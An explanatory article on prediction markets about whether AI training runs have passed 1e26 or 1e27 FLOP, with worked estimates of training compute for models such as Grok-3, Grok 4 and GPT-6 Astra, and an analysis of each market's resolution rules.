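# Manifold markets on AI training runs above 1e26 and 1e27 FLOP

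## What the markets ask and how to read their prices

Manifold is a prediction-market website where people bet play money on future events, and the price of a bet serves as a forecast. A few of its markets are about how much computation is used to train AI models, and whether any model has passed 1e26 or 1e27 floating-point operations. Developers rarely publish this figure, so most of the markets rely on estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models.

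A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. FLOPS, with a capital S, measures speed in steps per second. The number 1e26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and 1e27 is ten times as much. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 1e15 steps a second at full speed. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 H100s would reach 1e26 FLOP in about a month and 1e27 in nine or ten months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with 2.1e25 FLOP, about a fifth of the lower threshold.

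The 1e26 threshold drew attention because President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. His administration used the number again in January 2025 in an export-control plan, the Framework for AI Diffusion. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January. The first model above 1e26 in Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok-3, came out the following month. The 1e27 threshold interests forecasters mainly as the next power of ten. Using data to the end of 2025, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about half that amount.

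Metaculus, a forecasting site where people submit probabilities instead of bets, annulled its question *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) on the day of the revocation, apparently because of it. The question's 31 forecasters gave a 90% chance that, before 2026, the government would deem a model to have been trained with at least 1e26 FLOP. They were probably right that such a model would be trained, since Grok-3 came out well before the deadline, but the question depended on a government finding, and the reporting scheme behind that finding was gone.

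### How a price comes about

Manifold gives each new user 1,000 units of its play money, mana (written Ṁ). On a yes-or-no question, traders buy YES or NO shares. Each share pays Ṁ1 if its side is correct when the market resolves, and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks an event has an 80% chance expects to gain by buying YES at any price below Ṁ0.80, and a YES price of Ṁ0.70 is read as a 70% probability. Traders buy from an automated pool of shares. Buying YES raises the YES price and buying NO lowers it, and a given bet moves the price further when the pool is smaller.

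The person who creates a market writes its rules and usually decides the result, so traders are betting partly on how the creator will read those rules. The result can be YES, NO, one of several listed answers, or N/A, which cancels the market.

Manifold also shows a price before anyone has traded. *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced with >$1B total compute* showed 55% with no traders, presumably the level at which its creator opened it. *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^30 FLOP in China*, with a deadline of 2035, stood at 34% with one trader. The site displays both numbers in the same format as a price set by hundreds of traders.

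### The markets

Six Manifold markets relate to the two thresholds. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, opened *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?*, which divides the possible amounts into six ranges. The user Hedgehog's *How many FLOPs will go into training the first ASL-3 model?* is similar; ASL-3 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that call for stricter safeguards. The 1e27 threshold is one entry in a longer list, BayesianTom's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, which takes its questions from a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. A higher figure, 5e27, is an entry in mr_mino's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*. Besiroglu also opened *Will a lab train a >=1e26 FLOP state space model*, about an alternative design for language models. Matthew Barnett, who has also worked at Epoch, opened *Will a machine learning training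 run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China*.

| Market | Question | Deadline | Evidence accepted | Traders | Price and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 compute (Besiroglu) | How much FLOP did GPT-5's training take? | Release by end of 2027 | OpenAI's figure, otherwise the first credible estimate in Epoch's database | 17 | 31% for 4.5e26 to 1.4e27; 28% for 1.5e26 to 4.5e26; before GPT-5's release in August 2025 |
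| 1e27 public model (BayesianTom) | Is there a public model at 1e27 FLOP? | End of 2025 | No written rule | 61 on the whole list | 28%, 7 March 2026 |
| Epoch estimate above 5e27 (mr_mino) | Will Epoch estimate that a run exceeded 5e27 FLOP? | End of 2026 | Epoch's data or another official Epoch announcement | 248 on the whole list | Below 74%, June 2026 |
| State space model (Besiroglu) | Has a lab trained one with 1e26 FLOP or more? | End of 2025 | "Credible evidence" | 33 | 16%, undated |
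| First ASL-3 model (Hedgehog) | How much FLOP did its training take? | None | First credible report of a figure | 6 | 30% for 1e27; 26% for 3e26; after 24 November 2025 |
| China (Barnett) | Will there be a report of a run above 1e26 FLOP in China? | End of 2026 | Credible report with location and a valid calculation | 13 | 73%, 9 May 2026 |

The price given for the 5e27 entry is an upper bound, because the entry was missing from the list's top answers, whose prices ranged from 74% to 99%.

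None of the six markets is simply about when the first 1e26 or 1e27 FLOP model will appear. The closest question outside Manifold is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, which has a threshold of 1e27 FLOP and a deadline of 1 June 2027.

In the GPT-5 and ASL-3 markets, the answers exclude one another, so their prices add up to roughly 100%. On the lists by BayesianTom and mr_mino, each entry is a separate yes-or-no question with its own price. The trader count covers the whole list, so of the 61 people who bet on BayesianTom's predictions, perhaps only a handful bet on the one about 1e27. That entry was still trading at 28% more than two months after its deadline, so by then the price reflected how traders expected the creator to judge the evidence.

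When a market's answers are ranges with no gaps between them, a reader can add up the prices of the answers above a threshold to get the chance of exceeding it. Manifold's staff ran a market with a gap, *How much FLOP will be used to train the best language model*, about the best model with freely downloadable weights on 1 July 2025. One answer ended at 1e26 and the next began at 3e26, so a model trained with 2e26 FLOP would have fitted neither. The answers above the gap added up to about 41%, but some of the five traders may have bought the 3e26 answer because it was the closest to "just over 1e26".

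Manifold says its forecasts are within four percentage points of the true probability on average. Even if that holds across the site, it is weak evidence that a price set by six or 13 people is accurate. A thin market can still be well informed if one of its few traders knows something. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a trader who had signed that statement before its release, had heard a rumour about when it would come out, and stayed up to bet the moment it went public. An employee of an AI developer could do the same with a training-compute figure. But traders who explain their bets in these markets mostly work from public estimates.

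### The state space model market

Nearly all large language models are Transformers, which compare each piece of a text with the pieces before it, so the computation they need grows steeply with the length of the text. A state space model instead keeps a compact summary of the text so far and updates it with each new piece. Besiroglu created his market after Albert Gu and Tri Dao had introduced Mamba, a state space model that matched or beat Transformers of similar size on some tasks. He chose 1e26 FLOP as a proxy for spending. A run of that size would cost many millions of dollars even in 2025, so a lab that trained a state space model at that scale would be making a serious investment in the design.

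The market's price fell over time, from 25% when total trading volume was Ṁ1,948 to 22% at Ṁ2,098 and 16% at Ṁ2,472. These prices are undated, but we know their order because total volume can only grow. Such a decline is normal when a deadline approaches and nothing has happened. One trader gave a more specific reason for doubt, asking whether there was evidence that state space models work well with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models.

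Another asked whether hybrid models count, and the rules do not settle it. Developers often combine layers of both designs in one network, so a large hybrid was more likely to reach the threshold than a pure state space model. The 16% therefore depends on both the chance that such a run took place and the chance that Besiroglu would accept a hybrid. In the last comment, a user asks him whether the market resolves NO. A closed market keeps its final price until the creator resolves it, so the 16% is poor evidence that anyone still thought the event was that likely.

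### The China market

Barnett's rules are stricter than the title suggests. Before 1 January 2027, a credible source, such as a news outlet, a government or an academic paper, must report a training run above 1e26 FLOP. The report must state that the run took place in China and include a valid calculation. The market resolves NO if the report is later retracted or debunked, and as ambiguous if credible sources conflict without reaching a consensus. A Chinese company's training run in Malaysia would not count, nor would an undocumented run in China.

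An earlier market in the same series shows why the reporting requirement matters. Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^25 FLOP in China* had a deadline of the end of 2024. It stood at 77% with nine traders when one asked Barnett whether GLM-4, a Chinese language model, counted. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4 used 1.2e25 FLOP, which is above the market's threshold, and classes the estimate as high-precision. Under the rules, that estimate would not be enough without a qualifying report.

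On 19 April 2026, the price of the 1e26 market was 71%, with 13 traders and a total trading volume of Ṁ481. On 9 May, the price was 73% and the number of traders had not changed. Total volume had reached Ṁ539, about half of what Manifold gives one new user.

An automated account spent Ṁ44 on YES, out of Ṁ58 traded between those dates. Its first purchase, of Ṁ25, raised the price from 65% to 70%, and its second, of Ṁ19, raised it to about its 9 May level. The other Ṁ14 seems to have pushed the price down from 71% to 65% beforehand. Earlier in the spring, an automated trader had put Ṁ15 on NO when the price was 86%, with an order to keep buying until it reached 79%. This may have been the same account, which later mentioned 91 leftover NO shares from April, about the number that Ṁ15 buys at those prices. The account that bought YES had a new estimate of 75% and would pay no more than that,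 so the market's 73% mostly reflected one program's opinion.

That program's reasoning relies on wrong compute figures. It placed two Chinese models of 2024, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5 72B, at 0.15 to 0.30 of the threshold, and argued that a further three- to sevenfold increase by late 2026 was to be expected because frontier compute grows about fivefold a year. But the same comment gives DeepSeek-V3's training compute as 3.3e24, which is 0.033 of 1e26. Its figure for Qwen, 1.5e25, matches an estimate from Epoch AI's test of inferring models' compute from their benchmark scores. The true value was 7.9e24, or 0.079 of the threshold. Reaching the threshold therefore required about a 13-fold increase from Qwen or a 30-fold increase from DeepSeek-V3. Fivefold yearly growth would take DeepSeek-V3's figure to roughly 8e25 by December 2026, just short of the threshold, and Qwen's to about 3e26, so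 the corrected argument no longer clearly supports YES.

The trader arguing for NO also used a faulty number, claiming that the largest known training run in China was DeepSeek-V3, 33 times below the threshold. By mid-2025 Epoch listed several larger Chinese models, including Doubao-pro at 2.5e25 FLOP and GLM-4-Plus at 3.6e25, though the GLM-4-Plus figure is a low-precision estimate. Those two models are three to four times below the threshold. The trader's other two points are stronger: Chinese developers increasingly train on Nvidia chips in Singapore and Malaysia, and they seldom publish enough for others to calculate their training compute.

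Neighbouring markets are little help. The YES account wrote that a similar market priced below 50% would change its mind, but Barnett's other markets are just as thin. Probably in late 2024, prices in the series put the chance of a 1e26 run in China at 52% before 2026, 53% before 2027 and 64% before 2028. These prices are logically consistent, since a later deadline never has a lower chance, but they imply that 2026 added one percentage point and 2027 added 11, which no sensible view of growing compute would produce.

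Evidence from later in 2026 is more direct than the May price. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model released in July 2026, lists 104 billion active parameters, the ones used to process any one token (a piece of text). A common rule of thumb counts six operations per active parameter per token. By that rule, the model would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 1e26 FLOP in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the same rule gives 18 trillion.

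Hardware is less of an obstacle than it looks. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026. In an earlier Epoch summary, the largest known site already had the equivalent of about 700,000 H100 chips, and 7% of that is 49,000. A single run using all of that capacity at 40% of full speed would pass 1e26 FLOP in about two months. At 20%, which may be more realistic for Huawei's chips and software, it would take four. A YES resolution would still require someone to publish the calculation before the end of December.

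## How to estimate training compute that a developer has not disclosed

Such a calculation can start from several kinds of evidence, and some leave far more guesswork than others.

The best evidence is a figure from the developer, such as the 1.0e25 FLOP that Inflection AI reported when it announced its language model Inflection-2. More often, a developer gives only a comparison or a limit. Inflection later wrote that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4e24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI entered 1.0e25 instead, reasoning that Inflection-2.5 outperforms Inflection-2 and so probably took at least as much compute. That argument is weak because developers also learn to get more out of the same compute. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP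 model", according to a note that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. That is enough to rule the model out for a 1e26 market.

If a developer publishes a model's size and the length of its training data, anyone can estimate its training compute with the six-operations rule, which multiplies 6 × parameters × training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more. If training repeats the data, every pass counts. As with Kimi K3, only active parameters count. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13, or about 3.8e25 FLOP.

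Without those numbers, one can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the figures in its database, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Both methods work for Llama 3.1 405B, so it can be used to check that range. R&D World reports that its training took roughly 31 million H100-hours. The chips could have done 1.1e26 operations in that time at full speed but did 3.8e25, so their utilisation was 34%. Epoch prefers to count operations where it can, since outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation.

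Dividing a training cost by the price of a chip-hour gives an estimate of the chip-hours used. Anthropic also told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At $2 per H100-hour, about the rental price that Epoch AI uses, $40 million buys 20 million hours, which at 40% utilisation comes to 2.9e25 FLOP. Epoch's estimate from Anthropic's comments is 3.4e25, with a range from 1.1e25 to 1.0e26. The range is wide partly because "a few tens of millions" could mean $20 million or $80 million. It is also unclear what Anthropic paid per chip-hour and whether the cost includes failed runs and experiments.

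The last resort is to infer compute from benchmark scores. Using models with known compute, Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. To estimate another model's compute, it found the point on each curve that matched the model's score and took the median compute across benchmarks. Epoch tested the method by repeatedly leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The method gave 4.6e24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which actually used 1.0e24, and 2.6e25 for the largest Llama 3 model, which used 3.8e25.

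An average error of 2.2 would be tolerable for many purposes, but the models in the test date from 2024, and the method is less accurate for newer ones. Developers keep getting better results from the same compute, so the method overestimates the compute of newer models. Epoch declined to use it on Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for that reason. Epoch also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute on each answer and may score higher than their training compute would suggest. Nearly all the leading models of 2026 are reasoning models, so their scores do little to show whether any of them passed 1e27 FLOP.

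### Working out Grok-3

xAI pretrained Grok-3 on Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, with about 100,000 H100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. If pretraining took three months at 40% utilisation, the sum is 100,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds, or about 3e26 FLOP. Epoch's figure is 4.6e26, almost half as much again. Changing any one of the assumptions could close the gap:

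| Assumption | In the sum above | Needed to reach 4.6e26 |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 months | 4.4 months |
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 146,000 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 58% |
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit, at 29% utilisation |

A compute estimate depends on the number format used in training because chips work faster with less precise numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers as 1.979e15 operations a second, about twice its 16-bit speed. Epoch counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a developer that switches to 8-bit training can double its FLOP count on the same chips in the same time.

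If R&D World is right that Grok-3 took around 200 million GPU-hours, more time or more chips cannot explain the gap. That is what 100,000 chips use in 83 days, slightly less than three months. A utilisation of 58% would be above the typical range and far above Meta's 34%. Training in 8-bit numbers would close the gap at an ordinary utilisation, but it is unclear whether xAI did this.

The difference may instead come from Elon Musk's comparisons with Grok-2, xAI's previous model. When he announced that pretraining was complete, he wrote that it took ten times more compute than Grok-2. Epoch estimates Grok-2 at 3.0e25, and ten times that is 3e26, which matches the chip calculation. Musk has also mentioned a multiple of 15, which gives 4.5e26, almost exactly Epoch's figure. But according to R&D World, the 15 compares Colossus with xAI's previous supercomputer, and a machine 15 times as powerful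 may have run for a shorter time.

The estimate of 3e26 FLOP for Grok-3 looks somewhat better supported than 4.6e26, and both are well above 1e26. If training took 200 million GPU-hours, utilisation would have to be under 14% for the total to fall below 1e26.

### Epoch's confidence labels

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels its entries Confident, Likely or Speculative, meaning that the true value is within a factor of 3, 10 or 30 of the listed one, respectively. Since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, these ranges have been 90% intervals, so the true value should fall outside the range for about one entry in ten. A single label covers a model's training compute, parameter count and dataset size and reflects the least certain of them, so a model with a solid compute estimate can have a poor label because its parameter count is a guess.

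Epoch's mid-2025 table of models above 1e25 FLOP uses different labels, which are high-precision, low-precision and speculative. For many models, these correspond in order to the database's labels, but there are exceptions. An operation count from published details is Confident under the database's rules and high-precision in the table. GPT-4 is Epoch's example of a Speculative estimate, because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware, but the table lists it as low-precision. The table lists Grok-3 as high-precision, although Epoch's guide treats an unreported number format as a reason to move an estimate from Confident to Likely. The table also uses "speculative" for models such as o1 and o3, for which it gives no figure.

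If "high-precision" means within a factor of 3, Grok-3's training compute is between 1.5e26 and 1.4e27 FLOP. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 99% chance that Grok-3 passed 1e26 and about a 12% chance that it passed 1e27. With a factor of 10, the range would be 4.6e25 to 4.6e27, and the chance that it passed 1e26 would fall to about 86%.

The GPU-hours give a narrower estimate than the label does. To pass 1e27 FLOP in 200 million GPU-hours, xAI would have needed about 70% of the H100's peak 8-bit speed, well above what large runs usually achieve.

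### The first model above 1e26

Grok-3 came out on 17 February 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 ten days later. Epoch's mid-2025 table gives GPT-4.5 a low-precision estimate of 6.4e25 FLOP, but OpenAI's talk of a tenfold scale-up from GPT-4 implies about 2e26. The two figures differ by a factor of three, which is within the likely error of a low-precision estimate, so GPT-4.5 may well have crossed the 1e26 threshold too, though later than Grok-3.

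Epoch speculatively estimates that Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, took 1.5e26 FLOP to train. Epoch had no chip or data figures for the model, so it reasoned from Anthropic's smaller models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took between 1e25 and 4e25 FLOP, Claude Sonnet 4 may have been a scaled-up version of it, and Opus 4 was larger still. Epoch concluded that Opus 4 probably took between 5e25 and 2e26 FLOP, a range with the 1e26 threshold in the middle.

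Gemini 2.0 Pro is a stronger candidate for the first model above 1e26 FLOP. Google released an experimental version on 5 February 2025, twelve days before Grok-3. Epoch AI judges only that it probably passed 1e25, but Google had the hardware for a much larger run. In December 2024 it had announced clusters of 100,000 of its own chips, each about as fast as an H100. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023, so such gaps are common. Grok-3 may be considered the first model above 1e26 partly because xAI disclosed more about its training than Google did.

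### Whether any model has passed 1e27

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. Epoch estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but cautions that xAI's statements about it are often vague. To reach 5e26 FLOP in that many chip-hours, the H100s would have to run at about 56% of their 16-bit peak. At the 34% that Meta achieved, the same chip-hours would yield 3e26 FLOP.

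Low chip utilisation during reinforcement learning is another reason to suspect a lower number. xAI presented Grok 4 as having the same pretraining compute as Grok 3, with far more reinforcement learning on top. During reinforcement learning, the model generates long answers one token at a time, and the chips are idle much of the time while data loads from memory. Utilisation may be three or four times lower than in pretraining. Three months of reinforcement learning on 100,000 H100s would then add only about 9e25 FLOP, for a total of around 4e26. Some people have suggested that xAI reached 1e27, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calls that claim dubious.

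Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of 1e27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs and that he did not expect a new pretraining run of that size until 2027. He said this after GPT-5 came out, which used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 200,000 H100s would take nearly five months to complete such a run. It would take fewer chips or less time with newer hardware.

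GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented candidate. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, in its largest run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the hardware as Grace Blackwell, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). That article gives the figure as 100,000 server racks, which must be a mistake, because each rack holds 72 GPUs and 100,000 racks would hold more than seven million.

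Each of these GPUs peaks at about 2.5e15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 5e15 with 8-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would do 8e26 FLOP in three months of 16-bit training, or 1.6e27 in 8-bit. The 16-bit run would take almost four months to reach 1e27. If reinforcement learning took up much of the time, the total would be lower. Astra more likely than not passed 1e27, but the length of the run and the number format are unknown, so half that figure is also believable.

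For Anthropic's Claude Mythos, even the number of chips is a guess. Anthropic probably had one to two gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. If it gave 300 megawatts to a single pretraining run, it could have powered about 200,000 H100s, or 300,000 Amazon Trainium 2 chips with similar total speed. Three months of 8-bit training at 40% utilisation would then come to about 1.3e27 FLOP. The total would be just under 1e27 at 30% utilisation, or about 6e26 with 16-bit training at 40%. Mythos therefore plausibly crossed 1e27 FLOP, but this estimate depends on a power figure that Anthropic has not confirmed.

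Less information is public about other recent models. Musk has said that xAI was training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, and Grok 5 may be one of them. If an eighth of the larger model's parameters were active, xAI would need about 130 trillion training tokens to reach 1e27 FLOP, more than eight times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. There is apparently no public chip or token count for Google's Gemini 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable or Meta's Muse Wonder.

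Epoch may yet publish estimates for some of these models. It updated its database on 24 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The downloadable file is a better guide than the website summary, which may have been out of date when it ranked Grok 4 first in September. The summary gave a total of over 3,200 models that month, and by November the count was over 3,700. Epoch generally adds major models within two weeks of their release, but new entries don't always include a compute figure. Grok 4's top ranking, less than three weeks after Astra's debut, is therefore only weak evidence that Astra fell short of 1e27.

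## How to decide whether a threshold has been crossed under a market's rules

A new Epoch figure would settle some of these markets and leave others open, depending on their rules. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question has the most explicit rules of any on the 1e27 threshold. It opened on 17 September 2025 and has separate answers for U.S. and non-U.S. developers. The developer's nationality determines which answer applies, regardless of where the training takes place, so a Chinese company's training run in Malaysia would count as non-U.S. In December 2025, the initiative's forecasters gave an 81% chance that a U.S. developer would train a model above the threshold before June 2027 and a 55% chance that a non-U.S. developer would, according to its *Forecasted Questions*.

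### Whose figure counts

Under RAND's rules, a developer's own statement takes precedence over Epoch's estimate. Developers know how much compute they used, but they rarely give a usable number. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's description of a tenfold scale-up suggests a total above 1e26, while Epoch's estimate is below that. RAND accepts only "direct statements" about the amount of compute, and a multiple of an undisclosed number probably doesn't qualify, so Epoch's estimate would prevail. A more lenient resolver could decide that GPT-4.5 crossed the threshold.

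Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used less than 1e26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes post-training. But "most" doesn't identify any model, and one reply pointed out that Claude Mythos and Fable could still have used more. The statement therefore can't settle a question about either of them.

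RAND ignores Epoch's confidence labels, so a speculative estimate of 1.1e27 would count as much as a well-documented one. Ignoring the labels is more reasonable than it sounds, because the chance that a model really crossed the threshold also depends on how far the estimate is from it. The table shows the chance that a model really passed 1e27, assuming that Epoch's figure is the middle of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that the labels' ranges are accurate.

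| Epoch's figure | Confident | Likely | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1e27 | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| 2e27 | 85% | 69% | 63% |
| 3e27 | 95% | 78% | 70% |

If a model's listed estimate is 1.1e27 FLOP, the chance that its training run actually exceeded 1e27 is only slightly better than even, even if the estimate is rated Confident. A market creator who wants only clear cases would do better to require a margin, such as a listed figure of at least 2e27, than to exclude speculative entries. Excluding them would also remove important models such as Claude Opus 4.

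### What counts as training, and by when

Post-training used to take too little compute to affect whether a model crossed a threshold. Until about September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Today a developer might use 7e26 FLOP for pretraining and 4e26 for reinforcement learning, and the model would pass 1e27 only if the market's rules counted both.

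RAND's rules don't mention post-training, but they include it indirectly by relying on Epoch AI's database. *Records*, Epoch's guide to the database's fields, defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning. If a developer builds on an existing model, Epoch includes that model's compute too. A resolver who wanted to count only pretraining could seldom subtract the rest, because Epoch gives a separate fine-tuning figure for only 260 of its 3,731 models.

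Epoch's figure excludes experiments and abandoned runs, which can use far more compute than the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Including experiments and abandoned runs could multiply a model's total several times, though by less than ten, because experiments use chips less efficiently. It is less clear how to count compute when a small model learns from text that a larger one generated. Epoch AI raises the possibility of adding the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's, but does not decide whether to do so.

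The result can also depend on which date the market uses. Suppose a developer finishes a training run in November, releases the model in February, and Epoch publishes an estimate in April. If the deadline is 31 December, a market about training should resolve YES, but a market about releases should resolve NO. A market that requires evidence by the deadline should also resolve NO. Manifold's state space model market, for example, required credible evidence to exist by 1 January 2026.

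RAND uses the publication date in Epoch AI's database, which can be the date a model was published, announced or released. An announcement may come well before the model is finished. For example, Epoch listed Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth while it was still in training, with a preliminary estimate of 5.2e25 FLOP.

If a model qualifies, RAND resolves the question as of that model's publication date and doesn't score later forecasts. GPT-6 Astra, for example, came out in September 2026. If Epoch eventually lists it at 1e27 FLOP or more, RAND wouldn't score any forecasts about U.S. developers made after its release, including those from people who had worked out that Astra probably qualified.

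### Revised and missing estimates

Some markets, including those on GPT-5 and ASL-3, can settle on the first credible estimate. This gives traders a quick and final answer, but the estimate may be wrong. The first estimate for Behemoth, for example, was bound to need updating because the model was still in training. A market can instead use the figure Epoch AI lists on a fixed later date. The resolver should then save a copy of the database, because Epoch AI's changelog covers changes to the documentation, not to individual estimates.

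RAND has no general rule for revisions, but it will void the question if new information shows that a model published before the question opened had already used 1e27 FLOP. This is meant to stop people from forecasting something that has already happened. But Grok 4 came out two months before the question opened, and Epoch lists it at half the threshold. If Epoch doubled that estimate, or xAI announced a figure of 1e27, RAND would void the question even if several later models had clearly passed the threshold.

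When a model has no compute estimate, a market's creator can wait, resolve NO or resolve N/A. RAND waits for Epoch to publish one, with no time limit. It will consult experts if Epoch stops publishing estimates altogether, but it has no rule for a single model that Epoch gives no estimate for. Waiting for a while is reasonable because Epoch often adds a model first and its compute later, according to Epoch AI's *Database updates*. Barnett's China market resolves NO if there is no qualifying report by the deadline.

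Traders in Manifold's *End of pre-training era for language models* bet on whether any language model would use more compute for fine-tuning than for pretraining before 2026. In January 2026 the creator found the answer unclear and reopened the market until the end of the year. If the answer is still unclear then, the market resolves N/A. One trader suggested Grok 4 as the strongest candidate but called the evidence weak.

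Resolving a market N/A when nobody knows the answer distorts the price, even though it looks like the fairest result. Traders get their mana back, so they can ignore that possibility when they bet. Suppose there is a 20% chance of clear evidence for YES, a 5% chance of clear evidence for NO and a 75% chance of neither, which would lead to N/A. A YES share is then worth Ṁ0.80, because YES is four times as likely as NO if the market pays out. This imbalance is realistic for compute thresholds, since one disclosure can prove that a model crossed the line, but proving that no model did would take figures for all the plausible candidates.

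### The 1e27, 5e27 and ASL-3 markets

BayesianTom's entry on a public 1e27 FLOP model by the end of 2025 leaves almost all of these points open. He wrote that he would avoid questions that are impossible to resolve accurately, and gave a secret OpenAI model as an example, so "public" presumably means released. But he named no source for the compute figure and set no deadline for the evidence to appear. As 2025 ended, he asked traders for evidence on each side. The price fell from 57% in October 2025, when the list had 44 traders, to 28% on 7 March 2026, when the entry was still unresolved.

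The evidence favours NO. The largest known run of 2025 was Grok 4's, at about half the threshold, and its chip-hours suggest the true figure is lower. Google's leading models of that year have no public compute figure, so there is a small chance that one of them crossed the threshold. But 28% seems too high for that chance alone, and some of it may reflect doubt about how BayesianTom would decide.

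Mr_mino's rule for the 5e27 entry is much clearer, because only Epoch's own estimate matters. So a speculative estimate from Epoch should count, and a run that Epoch hasn't assessed should not. In June 2026, mr_mino said he planned to resolve all the questions on his list around 1 January 2027.

This market is also very likely to resolve NO. The 8-bit calculation that gives Astra 1.6e27 FLOP implies that a developer would have needed more than 300,000 of the same GPUs for three months to reach 5e27. A model released in late December could also miss the deadline because Epoch had not yet estimated its compute.

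On another entry in the list, about whether GPT-4o would remain free, mr_mino first thought he still had free access, then found he was on a paid plan. A trader argued for N/A because GPT-4o had not been free when the year began, but mr_mino chose NO. That gives traders some reason to expect him to choose NO rather than N/A if Epoch publishes nothing.

For the ASL-3 market, Hedgehog had to decide which model counted before anyone could look up its compute. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, but as a precaution, without having determined that the model required them. On 24 November 2025, Hedgehog wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 qualified more clearly than earlier models and that he would count it unless someone argued convincingly against it. The market was still open on 7 February 2026, pending a credible report of Opus 4.5's training compute.

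The choice of model probably changes the result. For Opus 4, Epoch's estimate of 1.5e26 would have supported the 1e26 answer, which was trading at only 6%. No such estimate is available for Opus 4.5. Anthropic's December statement doesn't cover Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, because it is limited to models released in 2026. The statement still makes a low figure more likely, because it would be odd for Opus 4.5 to have used several times more compute than most of its successors. In February, the 3e26 and 1e27 answers traded at a combined 56%, which now looks too high.

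If traders disagree about whether a report is credible, Hedgehog may settle the question with a one-week poll on Manifold, but people who have bet on the market could vote in it. In a dispute about how to estimate the compute, he would follow Epoch's methods.

### The annulled Metaculus question

Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, probably because Biden's executive order was revoked that day, though Metaculus gave no reason on the question's page. A later order, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked order. It was then unclear which office would make the finding that the question depended on.

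The question could reasonably have stayed open. The government might have found out about a large run in some other way before the end of 2025, and if it hadn't, the literal answer would have been NO. Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, so forecasters could have allowed for that. A NO would have penalised those who didn't, but most of them had probably been trying to predict the size of training runs, and they were right about that. Annulment was kinder, though it meant that the 90% forecast was never scored. RAND plans to consult experts if Epoch stops publishing, which protects its question from a similar annulment.

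### Relying on one estimator

Relying on Epoch makes a market much easier to resolve because Epoch's database is free, its methods are public, and traders can look up the same figure as the creator. BayesianTom's market had no named source, and traders still had no answer more than two months after the deadline. A rule like Barnett's, which relies on a consensus among credible sources when reports conflict, leaves room for argument about which sources are credible.

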